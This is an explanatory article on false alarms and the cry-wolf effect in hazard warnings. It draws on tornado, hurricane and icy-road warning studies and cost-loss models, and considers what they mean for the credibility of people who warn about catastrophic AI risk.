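# False alarms, cry-wolf effects and backlash against AI safety advocates

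## What counts as a false alarm, and how one can cost a warner credibility

A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not happen. Weather forecasters, public health officials and others who issue warnings for a living have long worried that each false alarm makes the public a little less willing to act on the next warning. In the cry-wolf effect, as this is usually called, earlier false alarms reduce people's trust in later warnings or their response to them. In recent years, the same worry has extended to people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm.

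The cry-wolf effect is named after one of Aesop's fables. A shepherd boy amuses himself by shouting that a wolf is attacking the flock, and the villagers run up the hill for nothing. When a wolf does come, they stay at home, and it eats the sheep. The Greek version ends with the moral that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. The villagers have learned about the boy's honesty but nothing about how hard it is to spot a wolf.

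The boy in the fable lies, but most real warners believe what they say, so the fable is a poor guide to them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) retells it with a boy who shouts whenever he honestly thinks a wolf is likely enough to justify the villagers' trouble. Based on a rough comparison of the value of sheep and an hour's work, a one-in-ten chance is enough. A boy who follows that rule and judges the odds perfectly could still be wrong as often as nine times in ten. The villagers in the fable lost patience when about two in three alarms were false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake was perhaps to "overestimate the rationality of the villagers".

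### Counting false alarms

A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways, and the standard illustration is a real one. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began forecasting, twice a day, whether tornadoes would form in each of eighteen regions of the United States. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives the counts in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*:

| | A tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
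| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (all clears) |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings for events that do not happen. Finley gave 100 tornado warnings and 72 were false alarms, so his ratio was 72%.

Of Finley's 100 tornado warnings, 72 were false alarms. He claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. It would also have missed all 51 tornadoes. A fairer comparison is with 100 warnings scattered at random over the same days and regions. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that these would have hit about two tornadoes, against Finley's 28. A forecaster whose warnings are wrong nearly three times in four can therefore still know a great deal. According to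 Stephenson, Finley seems to have over-warned mainly because there were few observers, in which case some of his false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported.

The false alarm *rate*, a second measure with almost the same name, divides the same 72 false alarms by all 2,752 occasions on which no tornado came. For Finley it is 2.6%. Specialists often confuse the two measures. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction by researchers who had confused them in an earlier paper, surveyed 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals and found that 10 used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Roulston and Smith write "rate" where they mean the ratio. The ratio is more useful for judging credibility, since people remember the warnings they received and seldom count the quiet days when nobody warned them.

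Ordinary usage is looser still. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, Brenda Mackie reports that the public sometimes has trouble telling a false alarm from a near miss. She defines a near miss as an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not.

### Four reasons why nothing happened

The table records whether the event happened but not why, and the reason matters a good deal when people decide whether to believe the same warner again.

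Suppose an engineer warns a town that the dam above it may fail, and the town stays dry. She may have misread a pressure gauge when the dam was never in danger, in which case her warning was mistaken. She may have given a one-in-twenty chance that the spring flood would run over the top, and her estimate could still have been sound even though the flood turned out to be small. The water company may have believed her, drained half the reservoir and rebuilt the spillway in time, so that her warning kept the town dry. Or she may have said that the dam would probably fail within thirty years, and only six have passed.

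A resident sees the same dry street in every case. The definition above ignores why the street stayed dry, so the misread gauge, the small flood and the rebuilt spillway all count as false alarms. The thirty-year warning does not belong in any cell of the table until the dam fails or the thirty years run out.

Telling the cases apart takes different kinds of evidence. Inspection may reveal that a gauge was misread. A claimed probability is much harder to check, because one outcome is almost no evidence for or against it. Testing the engineer's estimates takes a record of many dams. If she has given two hundred dams a one-in-twenty chance of failing, about ten should have failed if her estimates are right. Crediting the repairs requires showing that the dam would have failed without them, ideally by comparing it with a similar dam that nobody repaired. A warning about the future needs a date,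 or it can remain unresolved indefinitely.

A warner who was simply wrong has good reason to pick one of the kinder descriptions. "I only gave a probability" and "you are safe because you listened" are sometimes true, but a crank would say the same things. The cases can also overlap, since the engineer might have exaggerated the danger and still prompted repairs the dam needed.

Much of the disagreement over sound warnings of unlikely events is about what exactly the warner said. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a boy shouts on three days that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. Fewer villagers come each time, and on the third day the wolf eats everybody. The moral is that people should expect many false alarms before a rare catastrophe and should not take them as strong evidence that it will never come. One reader objected that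 if the boy shouts "5%", the villagers who hear "wolf" have misunderstood him, but if he shouts "wolf" whenever he privately puts the chance above 5%, they will understandably start to ignore him, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms.

The objection seems right, and it also applies to Roulston and Smith's honest boy. He weighs the odds for the villagers but doesn't tell them what the odds are, so they can't tell good judgment from nervousness. Mackie advises warning agencies to state the uncertainty every time. She compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which isn't a foolish purchase just because the house didn't burn. The comparison works best when people knew the odds beforehand.

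### From a quiet outcome to a weaker response

People may respond less to the next warning because they have lowered their estimate of the warner's accuracy, and to some extent they should. Suppose a villager thinks the boy is equally likely to be a good judge of wolves or a nervous child in a valley without wolves. The boy says he is 90% sure there is a wolf, and none appears. That outcome had a 10% chance if he is a good judge and was certain if he is merely nervous. The odds that he is a good judge therefore fall tenfold, which lowers the villager's confidence in him from 50% to about 9%.

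If the boy had said 5%, the same empty hillside would have lowered that confidence only from 50% to about 49%. It would take about 45 in a row to lower it to 9%. So the parable is right that a few false alarms at 5% prove very little, although a long enough run does count. A villager who hears only the word "wolf" will probably treat each of these alarms as a confident one.

Alert fatigue is a drop in response caused by the number or length of alerts, whether or not they were accurate. Someone woken by a siren five nights in a row may stay in bed on the sixth, even if the danger was real every time. Making the siren more accurate would not help much unless it also sounded less often.

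A false alarm can also cause resentment among the people who heeded it. Mackie, drawing on 1984 work by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, writes that they can feel that they have lost face and were foolish to believe the alarm, and can presume that their preparations were wasted. People who ignored the alarm don't have this embarrassment. Someone who has evacuated for nothing may also be readier to resist the next order because it feels like a threat to their freedom to choose, a response psychologists call reactance.

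Officials have a further reason to hold back. A minister who bought millions of doses of a vaccine the country turned out not to need may have to justify the spending to auditors and newspapers. That minister may buy less next time, even while trusting the scientists as much as before. Surveys of public trust would not detect this, though the weaker response could do more damage than public scepticism.

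People often assume they know how large these effects are. Before Hurricane Sandy reached the northeastern United States in October 2012, a resident told a reporter of a fear that people would tune out after so many false alarms. The National Weather Service was worried enough to ask anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution. Mackie quotes the resident to show why agencies take the problem seriously, but the resident was guessing how other people would behave, which is weak evidence that anyone did tune out. Mackie's summary of the research says that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio have become less effective over time, but that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as well as they did before.

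### The preparedness paradox

When a warning leads to successful prevention, the danger can look as if it had never been serious. This is called the preparedness paradox. The Bible has an early example. Jonah runs away rather than announce the destruction of Nineveh, and when he finally does, the people mend their ways and God spares the city, so the prophecy fails because they believed it. The phrase dates from at least 1949, when General Omar Bradley used it before a committee of the US Congress to mean that the country needed military preparedness even though the expense could bankrupt it. The phrase came back into use, in its present sense, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

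When a disaster is averted, people can give the warner little credit and even mistake the warning for a false alarm. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic, who is blamed for hitting the iceberg, would have received for missing it. The post also describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. The disaster did not happen, but countries had agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

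In *A strange paradox*, published in The Conversation in April 2020, the philosopher Maarten Boudry discussed a recent example from the Covid-19 epidemic. On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London had published a model of the epidemic in Britain. It projected that if the virus spread unchecked, about half a million people would die and demand for intensive care beds would be thirty times the supply. With the milder measures the government then favoured, it still projected about 250,000 deaths. Within days the government adopted much stricter measures, and the team's leader, Neil Ferguson, lowered his forecast of the death toll. Sceptics announced that he had admitted to being wrong. Ferguson replied that he had lowered the forecast because of the new measures, and that his estimate for a Britain without them had not changed.

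Boudry argues that critics of the lockdown have to compare its costs with the deaths that would have occurred without it, not with the actual death toll. He grants that the Imperial model may have been mistaken for other reasons. The comparison is also hard to make, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a lockdown, and frightened people stay at home even without an order. Still, the sceptics' inference fails even if their conclusion is true. Boudry expected that, because of this confusion, countries that contained the pandemic better would learn less from it for the next one.

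Many people call this the "prevention paradox", a term that originally referred to a different idea, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. As *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* explains, most of the burden of some diseases comes from people at low or moderate risk because there are so many of them. If 1,000 people each run a 10% risk and 99,000 each run a 1% risk, the small group will produce about 100 cases and the large one about 990. A measure that reaches everybody can then prevent more illness than one aimed at the people in most danger, while doing very little for any individual participant.

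Rose's paradox concerns where cases arise and who gains from preventing them. It holds before anyone has acted, so it doesn't involve misjudging anything after the fact. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that the public may give only weak support to a measure if a great many people must change their habits to spare a small number from illness. Preventing a disaster has the same political consequence, since it is also hard to find people who are grateful for it.

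### Why the question matters for AI

AI safety advocates are people and groups who publicly urge action against severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The worst event they warn of has not happened. A tornado forecaster with a poor reputation can regain credibility by correctly forecasting the next tornado, and the public can learn from a miss. Advocates who warn of a permanent loss of control cannot count on either, because the event that proved them right might leave nobody able to act on another warning. If earlier false alarms made people slower to respond, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

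It is also unclear whose record the public should judge. The reader who objected to the wolf parable added that warnings of global catastrophe resemble a village with many boys, each giving a different chance, from negligible to almost certain, that a wolf will come at some point. None of them says that a wolf is here now. If one warner predicts a date and is wrong, a listener who does not distinguish between warners may hold the mistake against all of them.

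Warners risk backlash as well as lost credibility. Backlash is organised or widespread hostility to warners or their proposals, and it can come from people who have stopped believing them or from people who believe them but object to the burdens of acting.

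## How many false alarms a warning system should accept

A warning system that never raises a false alarm is probably missing real events, so its operators have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Forecasters usually start by comparing the harm from a needless response with the harm from a danger that nobody acted on.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that responding to a warning costs C, whether or not the event comes, and prevents all of the damage. Doing nothing costs L if the event comes and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Responding is therefore cheaper whenever pL is greater than C, which is the same as

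p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. In the simplest case, it is also the right warning threshold, the probability above which the warner should issue a warning.

For Aesop's village, Roulston and Smith estimate that responding to an alarm costs $60, an hour's work for six villagers at $10 each, and that a wolf attack would cost $600, the value of three sheep at $200 each. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy's threshold for raising the alarm is a one-in-ten chance of a wolf.

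If his probabilities are sound, fewer than 90% of his warnings will be false, because on some days he will be nearly certain. The share of warnings that come true will equal the average probability on the days he warns. That average is 55% if every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. Real dangers are usually rarer, so most warnings come on days only a little above the threshold. If the average is 20%, four warnings in five will be false, but the villagers still gain by answering all of them. Ten responses cost $600 and prevent two attacks that would have cost $1,200.

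The threshold also affects how much time people get to respond. Earlier warnings usually rest on weaker signs, so longer lead times tend to mean more false alarms. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) models this trade-off, with people's response also depending on how they remember earlier alerts.

### When false alarms lower the response

The basic rule assumes that everyone acts on every warning. Roulston and Smith drop that assumption and let the compliance rate, the share of people who act on a warning, depend on the threshold. In their simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the compliance rate equals the threshold. If the boy warns whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, a tenth of the villagers come, and if he warns only when he is certain, they all do.

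Write t for the threshold and c for C/L. The average daily saving from the warnings, as a fraction of L, is then

t × (1 − t) × [(1 + t)/2 − c]

Here t is the compliance rate, 1 − t is the share of days with a warning, and the bracket is the average saving from each response. The saving is greatest when

t = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3

With c at 0.1, this gives a threshold of about 59%, nearly six times the one from the basic rule. The table applies the model to the village over 100 days, treating a 10% compliance rate as one full response to every ten warnings.

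| | Warnings | False alarm ratio | Responses | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warn at 10%, everyone complies** | 90 | 45% | 90 | $24,300 |
| **Warn at 10%, compliance 10%** | 90 | 45% | 9 | $2,430 |
| **Warn at 59%, compliance 59%** | 41 | 21% | 24 | about $10,100 |

The low threshold does badly because all the warnings sound alike. Villagers can't tell a day with a 12% chance of a wolf from one with a 95% chance, so the weak warnings reduce the response to the strong ones. If the boy stays silent on the doubtful days, he loses some chances to save sheep but gets a much better turnout when a wolf is likely.

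Even if responding cost almost nothing, the best threshold in this model would be about 58%. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the basic rule. Imperfect compliance is one possible justification.

But the model assumes a cry-wolf effect and does not show that one exists. It also assumes a strong one, in which villagers ignore nine warnings in ten even when more than half are true. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real relation between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood. They also try a version in which the frequency of high-probability forecasts and users' tolerance for false alarms can vary. Raising the threshold helps most when confident forecasts are fairly common and users are only mildly intolerant. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, it can cut total expected costs by more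 than half, and the best threshold in that case is about 30%.

When confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, the gain is under 5%. Such users respond only to warnings that are almost certain, which the forecaster can rarely give. A low threshold produces warnings that people ignore and a high one produces almost no warnings, so changing the threshold makes little difference. Many warnings about catastrophes probably fall into this category, which makes the advice to save credibility for when you're sure less useful for them than it sounds.

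In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) simulated a thousand years of floods in an imaginary community whose trust in warnings rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. Even when protective action was free, the community did best with a fairly high threshold for issuing warnings, because each false alarm weakened its response to later floods. Trust mattered more where strong defences made floods rare, because few people remembered one. The authors caution that data do not fully support their account of trust, and that researchers still dispute whether the cry-wolf effect exists for weather disasters.

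Warners can also lose trust by missing events, so staying silent does not always protect their reputation. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) gives the example of a smoke alarm, which people may switch off if it is too sensitive, but which lets the fire grow if it is not sensitive enough. She concludes that setting the threshold requires a value judgment about the two kinds of error.

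A warner who worries about reputation may also stop being candid. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, modelled a public agency that wants people to respond today but also wants them to believe it next time. Under its best policy, the agency was fully candid only when its reputation was moderate. It sometimes played threats down when its reputation was low and sometimes exaggerated them when its reputation was high.

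### How fast trust should fall

These models treat a loss of trust as a fact about the audience. As in the empty hillside example, a reasonable listener can work out how much trust to lose by comparing how often good and bad warners raise false alarms.

Suppose a careful warner's alarms come true 20% of the time and an alarmist's come true 2% of the time. A villager is 80% confident that the boy is careful, or odds of 4 to 1. Each alarm has an 80% chance of being false if he is careful and a 98% chance if he is an alarmist, so each false alarm multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. The villager's confidence falls to about 77% after one false alarm and about 34% after ten.

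A true alarm has a much larger effect than a false one, because it is ten times as likely to come from a careful warner as from an alarmist. If the boy's eleventh alarm is real, the villager's confidence that he is careful rises from 34% to 84%. That is higher than where it began, so ten false alarms and one true one are, taken together, better evidence of care than of alarmism.

As before, the villager needs a longer record to judge the warner when the probabilities are smaller. If the careful warner's alarms come true 2% of the time and the alarmist's 0.2%, it takes about 110 false alarms, rather than ten, to lower the villager's confidence to 34%. At one alarm a year, that would take longer than the villager's lifetime.

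### The case for warning often

Defenders of frequent warning start from the cost-loss rule. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting for each attack prevented, so a sincere warner should not be ashamed of a long run of them. But people often treat one unfulfilled warning as an embarrassment. Those who see a real but unlikely danger then keep quiet until it is undeniable, which defeats the purpose of having a lookout. On this view, warners should speak up whenever the odds justify it, and the public should hold them to account by scoring their predictions over a long period.

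There is good evidence for the fear of embarrassment, at least in imagined situations. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. The fear seems justified, since judges and lawyers in another study considered a decision to warn less justifiable when the disaster had not happened.

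One reply is that the warner and the listeners may have different cost-loss ratios. The shepherd boy might lose his livelihood if the flock dies, while his neighbours own a few sheep each and have fields to harvest. If his ratio is 1 in 100 and theirs is 1 in 10, an alarm at a 3% chance of a wolf makes sense for him but wastes their time. They will sensibly learn to stay at home, and then miss the alarm he gives at 50%. A wolf expert may also know very little about how many working days the village can lose before it goes hungry.

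The objection is much weaker if the boy gives the probability of a wolf, such as 3%, because each neighbour can then weigh it against their own costs. People would still disagree when they all have to act together. An advocate who asks for a two-year delay to a technology doesn't bear the same cost as the company that has to wait, and a more precise probability won't settle how much cost it is fair to impose on the company.

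The other reply is that scoring rewards vagueness. Someone who says "there will be a wolf attack eventually" can never be wrong, so they score better than a neighbour who names a month and probably misses. Listeners can partly correct for this by giving no credit for claims that nothing could refute. They can also ask what the warner expects to see first, which might be tracks by noon if large wolves are likely to come tonight.

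Even precise warnings can be hard to evaluate when the event is rare. In a parable by Woods (2022), a boy warns of wolves by shouting "5%". The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Over 100 days with five wolves, a boy who says 5% every day scores 0.0475. A boy who says 0% every day scores 0.05, which is almost as good, though the village would lose fifteen sheep by following his advice. A track record is much more informative when the warner says 1% on some days and 40% on others, and the wolves mostly come on the 40% days.

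### Giving the odds or giving advice

Roulston and Smith argue that a warning given without a probability contains hidden assumptions about what users stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate. They think forecasters who can't state and defend those assumptions should issue only probabilities and let users decide.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), Bolton and Katok tested how people respond to the two kinds of forecast. In their main study, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game. In one version, a player could pay 75 tokens for safety or risk losing 100. The chance of a loss averaged 50% but changed every round. Some players saw only the exact chance, some only advice to pay or take the risk, some both and some neither.

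Without a forecast, players do best on average by taking the risk, so advice to pay works like a warning. Players who saw only the advice paid on 62% of the occasions when they should have, compared with 88% of those occasions for players who saw only the probability and 82% for players who saw both. When the advice was to carry on as usual, players given plain advice did slightly better, carrying on 86% of the time, compared with 81% for those given probabilities.

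In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each wrong forecast lowered the odds that a player would follow a later call to change course. The odds fell by about 9% per error if the player saw only advice, and by about 5% if the player saw the probability. In a follow-up study, explaining how the advice was calculated did not clearly make players more likely to follow it.

This is decent evidence for stating the odds, though conditions in the game favored forecasters more than real conditions do. The probabilities were exactly right, nobody had reason to suspect the forecaster's motives, and players could lose at most about ten cents in a round. The count of wrong forecasts also included losses that followed advice to take the risk, so the experiment measured the effect of errors in general, not just false alarms.

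### Events that can happen only once

The cost-loss rule can still guide a single decision about a catastrophe, but it loses much of its practical appeal. A village that answers a hundred alarms can see that the sheep it saved were worth the hours of work, but a society guarding against an event that would end it may take precautions for decades without ever seeing the benefit. The threshold for acting also becomes extremely low. If the loss is a million times the cost of acting, the rule is to act whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in a million. No one can estimate such small chances reliably, so almost any frightening story would meet the threshold.

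Trust has a similar problem. In the worked example, one true alarm made up for ten false ones. But if no warnings can follow the first true alarm, a careful warner never gets that credit. Until the event happens, everyone who has warned of it has a false alarm ratio of 100% on warnings whose deadlines have passed, and their listeners' confidence can only stay level or fall.

Repeated warnings about one growing danger require a different calculation. The blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* imagines someone who takes increasing doses of a drug while a friend warns each time that the next dose might not be safe. The person survives 250 milligrams, then 500, decides that the friend is a fraud, and dies at 1,000. Surviving 500 milligrams shows that 500 was survivable, but it is much weaker evidence about 1,000. The friend would deserve to lose some trust if they had called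 each dose probably fatal, but not for saying that one of them eventually would be.

Smaller failures before a disaster can provide some of the missing evidence, if people agree on which ones to count. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student, Paul Fischbeck, warned NASA about the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat. They put the chance of an accident caused by the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, partly because technicians had found some poorly glued tiles. Safe flights could hardly test that estimate, because even if it was right, 68 flights had a 93% chance of passing without such an accident.

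NASA thought the estimate was too high and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. According to Paté-Cornell, the contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of poorly glued ones. Only one had come off in the first 68 flights, so the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate went back up to about 1 in 1,000. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry with a damaged heat shield. Debris seems to have first struck the edge of the left wing, which the 1990 study had mostly left out.

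## Tornado and winter weather warnings in the United States

American tornado warnings give researchers many cases in which to look for a cry-wolf effect, which can't be measured for an event that happens only once. The National Weather Service issues all the warnings and records how each one turned out. Its forecasters warn an area when radar or other evidence suggests that a tornado is on the ground or about to form, and the official advice is to take shelter at once. A warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force.

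About three in four warnings were false alarms in the years that researchers have studied most. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) reports false alarm ratios of 76%, 74% and 77% for fiscal years 2003 to 2005. The ratio has since fallen a little. The official goal is now 71% or less, and *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the agency had met it in nine of the last twelve years. The current ratio is therefore probably about 70%.

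A household can experience a much higher false alarm rate than the official figure. Until October 2007, each warning covered a whole county, so a tornado in one corner made the warning count as a success even for people thirty miles away who saw nothing. In *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Sutter and Erickson (2010) estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. Forecasters now warn a smaller area around the storm's likely path, a change that Sutter and Erickson expected to reduce the warned area by 70% to 75%.

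### Casualties where false alarms are common

If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should do more harm where false alarms have been common. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They used a regression to relate deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to the false alarm ratio in the area, holding constant other factors such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

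These effects are large, and casualty records don't depend on people's memories or stated intentions. But nobody observed what the victims did when the warning came, so the link to behavior is a guess. Places with many false alarms also differ from other places in ways that affect how many people die. False alarm ratios tend to be higher where radar coverage is poor and where few people live. The Southeast has very high ratios and also many mobile homes, which offer little protection. A regression can adjust only for measured differences, so others may remain.

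The count itself is also uncertain, because some of the false alarms may, like some of Finley's, have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

### What residents notice and what they do

Surveys can help explain why people respond less to warnings. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) matched a large regional survey with official records of warnings and tornadoes. People who thought the warning system made many errors tended to trust the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were also less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. People's beliefs about the system's accuracy partly reflected its actual record where they lived.

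These findings fit the full sequence expected from a cry-wolf effect, in which real errors lead people to perceive more errors, trust forecasters less and respond less to warnings. However, the response was measured only by what people said they would do. Distrust could also increase perceived errors, since someone who already distrusts forecasters will probably remember more of their mistakes.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of places that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had actually done. The calls took place between 2008 and 2010 and covered 17 events. The researchers finished the calls for each event within a month so that people would still remember. They then compared the answers with the county's official false alarm ratio over the previous three years.

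People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The published coefficients imply that each extra ten percentage points lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting by about 54%, as much as a difference of nearly 40 percentage points in the false alarm ratio.

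The same residents seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had official false alarm ratios above 50%. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict people's ratings, and the ratings did not predict what they had done. People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it. Alternatively, something else about those counties may have been the cause, rather than false alarms.

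The second possibility deserves weight because the sample included 804 people but only 17 events, so the county ratio could take at most 17 values. The events ranged from devastating tornadoes to two storms that produced no tornado, and a few unusual counties could create a spurious pattern. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part, and women and older people were overrepresented. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution".

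*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, did not find the effect. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016, and matched each person by postcode to their county's record over the previous five years. The average county false alarm ratio was 87% to 88%, but respondents guessed 39% on average, and their guesses had almost no correlation with the actual ratios. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had acted after receiving an alert.

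A calculation from the published coefficients and p-values suggests that the odds of acting are unlikely to drop by more than about 6% for each ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio, which is a third of the drop Trainor and colleagues estimated. Small or noisy samples therefore don't fully explain the null result. But nearly everyone in the sample lived with a very high ratio, and for about 30% of them it was 100%, so the surveys provide little evidence about what would happen if a county's ratio fell from 80% to 40%. People were also recalling tornadoes that may have happened some time earlier.

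People who *believed* that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for each ten points on their estimate. This is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. In 2017, Jauernic and Van Den Broeke had found the reverse, that people who perceived a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to seek shelter. One explanation is that people who follow the weather closely are more likely both to notice false alarms and to take shelter.

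Lim and colleagues also asked how people felt when no tornado came. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher than during the warning and gratitude 1.4 points higher. Anger didn't change, and embarrassment rose by only about 0.1. The resentment that Mackie described seems to be rare when the precaution is only half an hour in a hallway.

### Why the results conflict

Residents and forecasters often mean different things by a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term in their own words. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

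Someone in the 35% who thinks the local forecasters are competent will report hardly any false alarms, even in a county where three out of four warnings are not followed by the predicted weather. That would help explain why people's estimates are so low and so weakly related to the actual record. It also means a survey question about "false alarms" may mostly measure what people think of the forecasters' honesty and competence.

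The studies also differed in how they measured false alarms and people's responses. Only two, Trainor's and Lim's, compared the actual false alarm ratio with people's own reports of what they had done, and their results differ. Ripberger and colleagues compared people's perceptions of false alarms with how they said they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Simmons and Sutter used the actual ratio but could infer people's responses only from casualties.

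The field evidence does not rule out a cry-wolf effect, but it supports a modest one at most. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, villagers ignore nine in ten warnings when the warning threshold is low. Surveys of this size would almost certainly have detected a response to false alarms that strong.

### Hurricane evacuations

False alarms should do more damage when the precaution is more disruptive, and leaving home for several days is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement. In 1996, officials in North and South Carolina ordered evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina and largely missed South Carolina, so coastal residents of South Carolina had two false alarms in one season.

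Dow and Cutter (1998) studied how those residents responded to the repeated evacuation orders. *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006) summarizes their results: the orders had not deterred residents from evacuating again. Residents treated an official order as one consideration among several and expected to look at other weather information and their own circumstances next time. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) cites earlier field data consistent with this, suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will leave again in a later emergency.

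Hurricanes may be a favorable case for forecasters, because people can watch a hurricane approach for days and see it turn aside, so they know why the alarm was false. A tornado warning gives them minutes, and the Weather Service doesn't normally tell them afterwards what happened.

The fact that many people ignore evacuation orders is, by itself, poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, about 40% of residents stayed despite mandatory orders and a warning of "certain death". According to LeClerc, some people resist orders mainly because they feel that officials haven't considered their particular situation.

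Barnes also surveyed 419 residents of Denver's floodplains. 77% disagreed that one or two false alarms or close calls would reduce their confidence in later warnings, and 78% wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms. However, only about one in six recipients returned the questionnaire, and Barnes cautions that people may not do what they say. Barnes also asked about only one or two false alarms, far fewer than residents of tornado-prone areas will get.

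### An experiment with icy roads

Laboratory experiments avoid the differences between counties by randomly assigning who gets more false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, ran what seems to be the first controlled test of the effect for weather warnings. According to LeClerc's dissertation, the analysis covered 354 University of Washington students, who played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%.

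Most of the students saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program on whether to salt. LeClerc varied the probability of freezing at which the program recommended salting. Every version had 18 freezing nights. In the table, compliance compares how often students made the recommended choice with how often a control group made it without seeing the advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

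| Program advised salt at | Times advised | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10% or more** | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| **20% or more** | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| **30% or more** | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| **40% or more** | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold from the ideal 20% to 10% added nine false alarms. Trust fell by 0.3 points on the six-point scale, and compliance with the advice fell from 16% above the control group to 5% above it. Students also made worse decisions. So a cry-wolf effect exists under controlled conditions, though the loss of trust was small and trust was low in every group.

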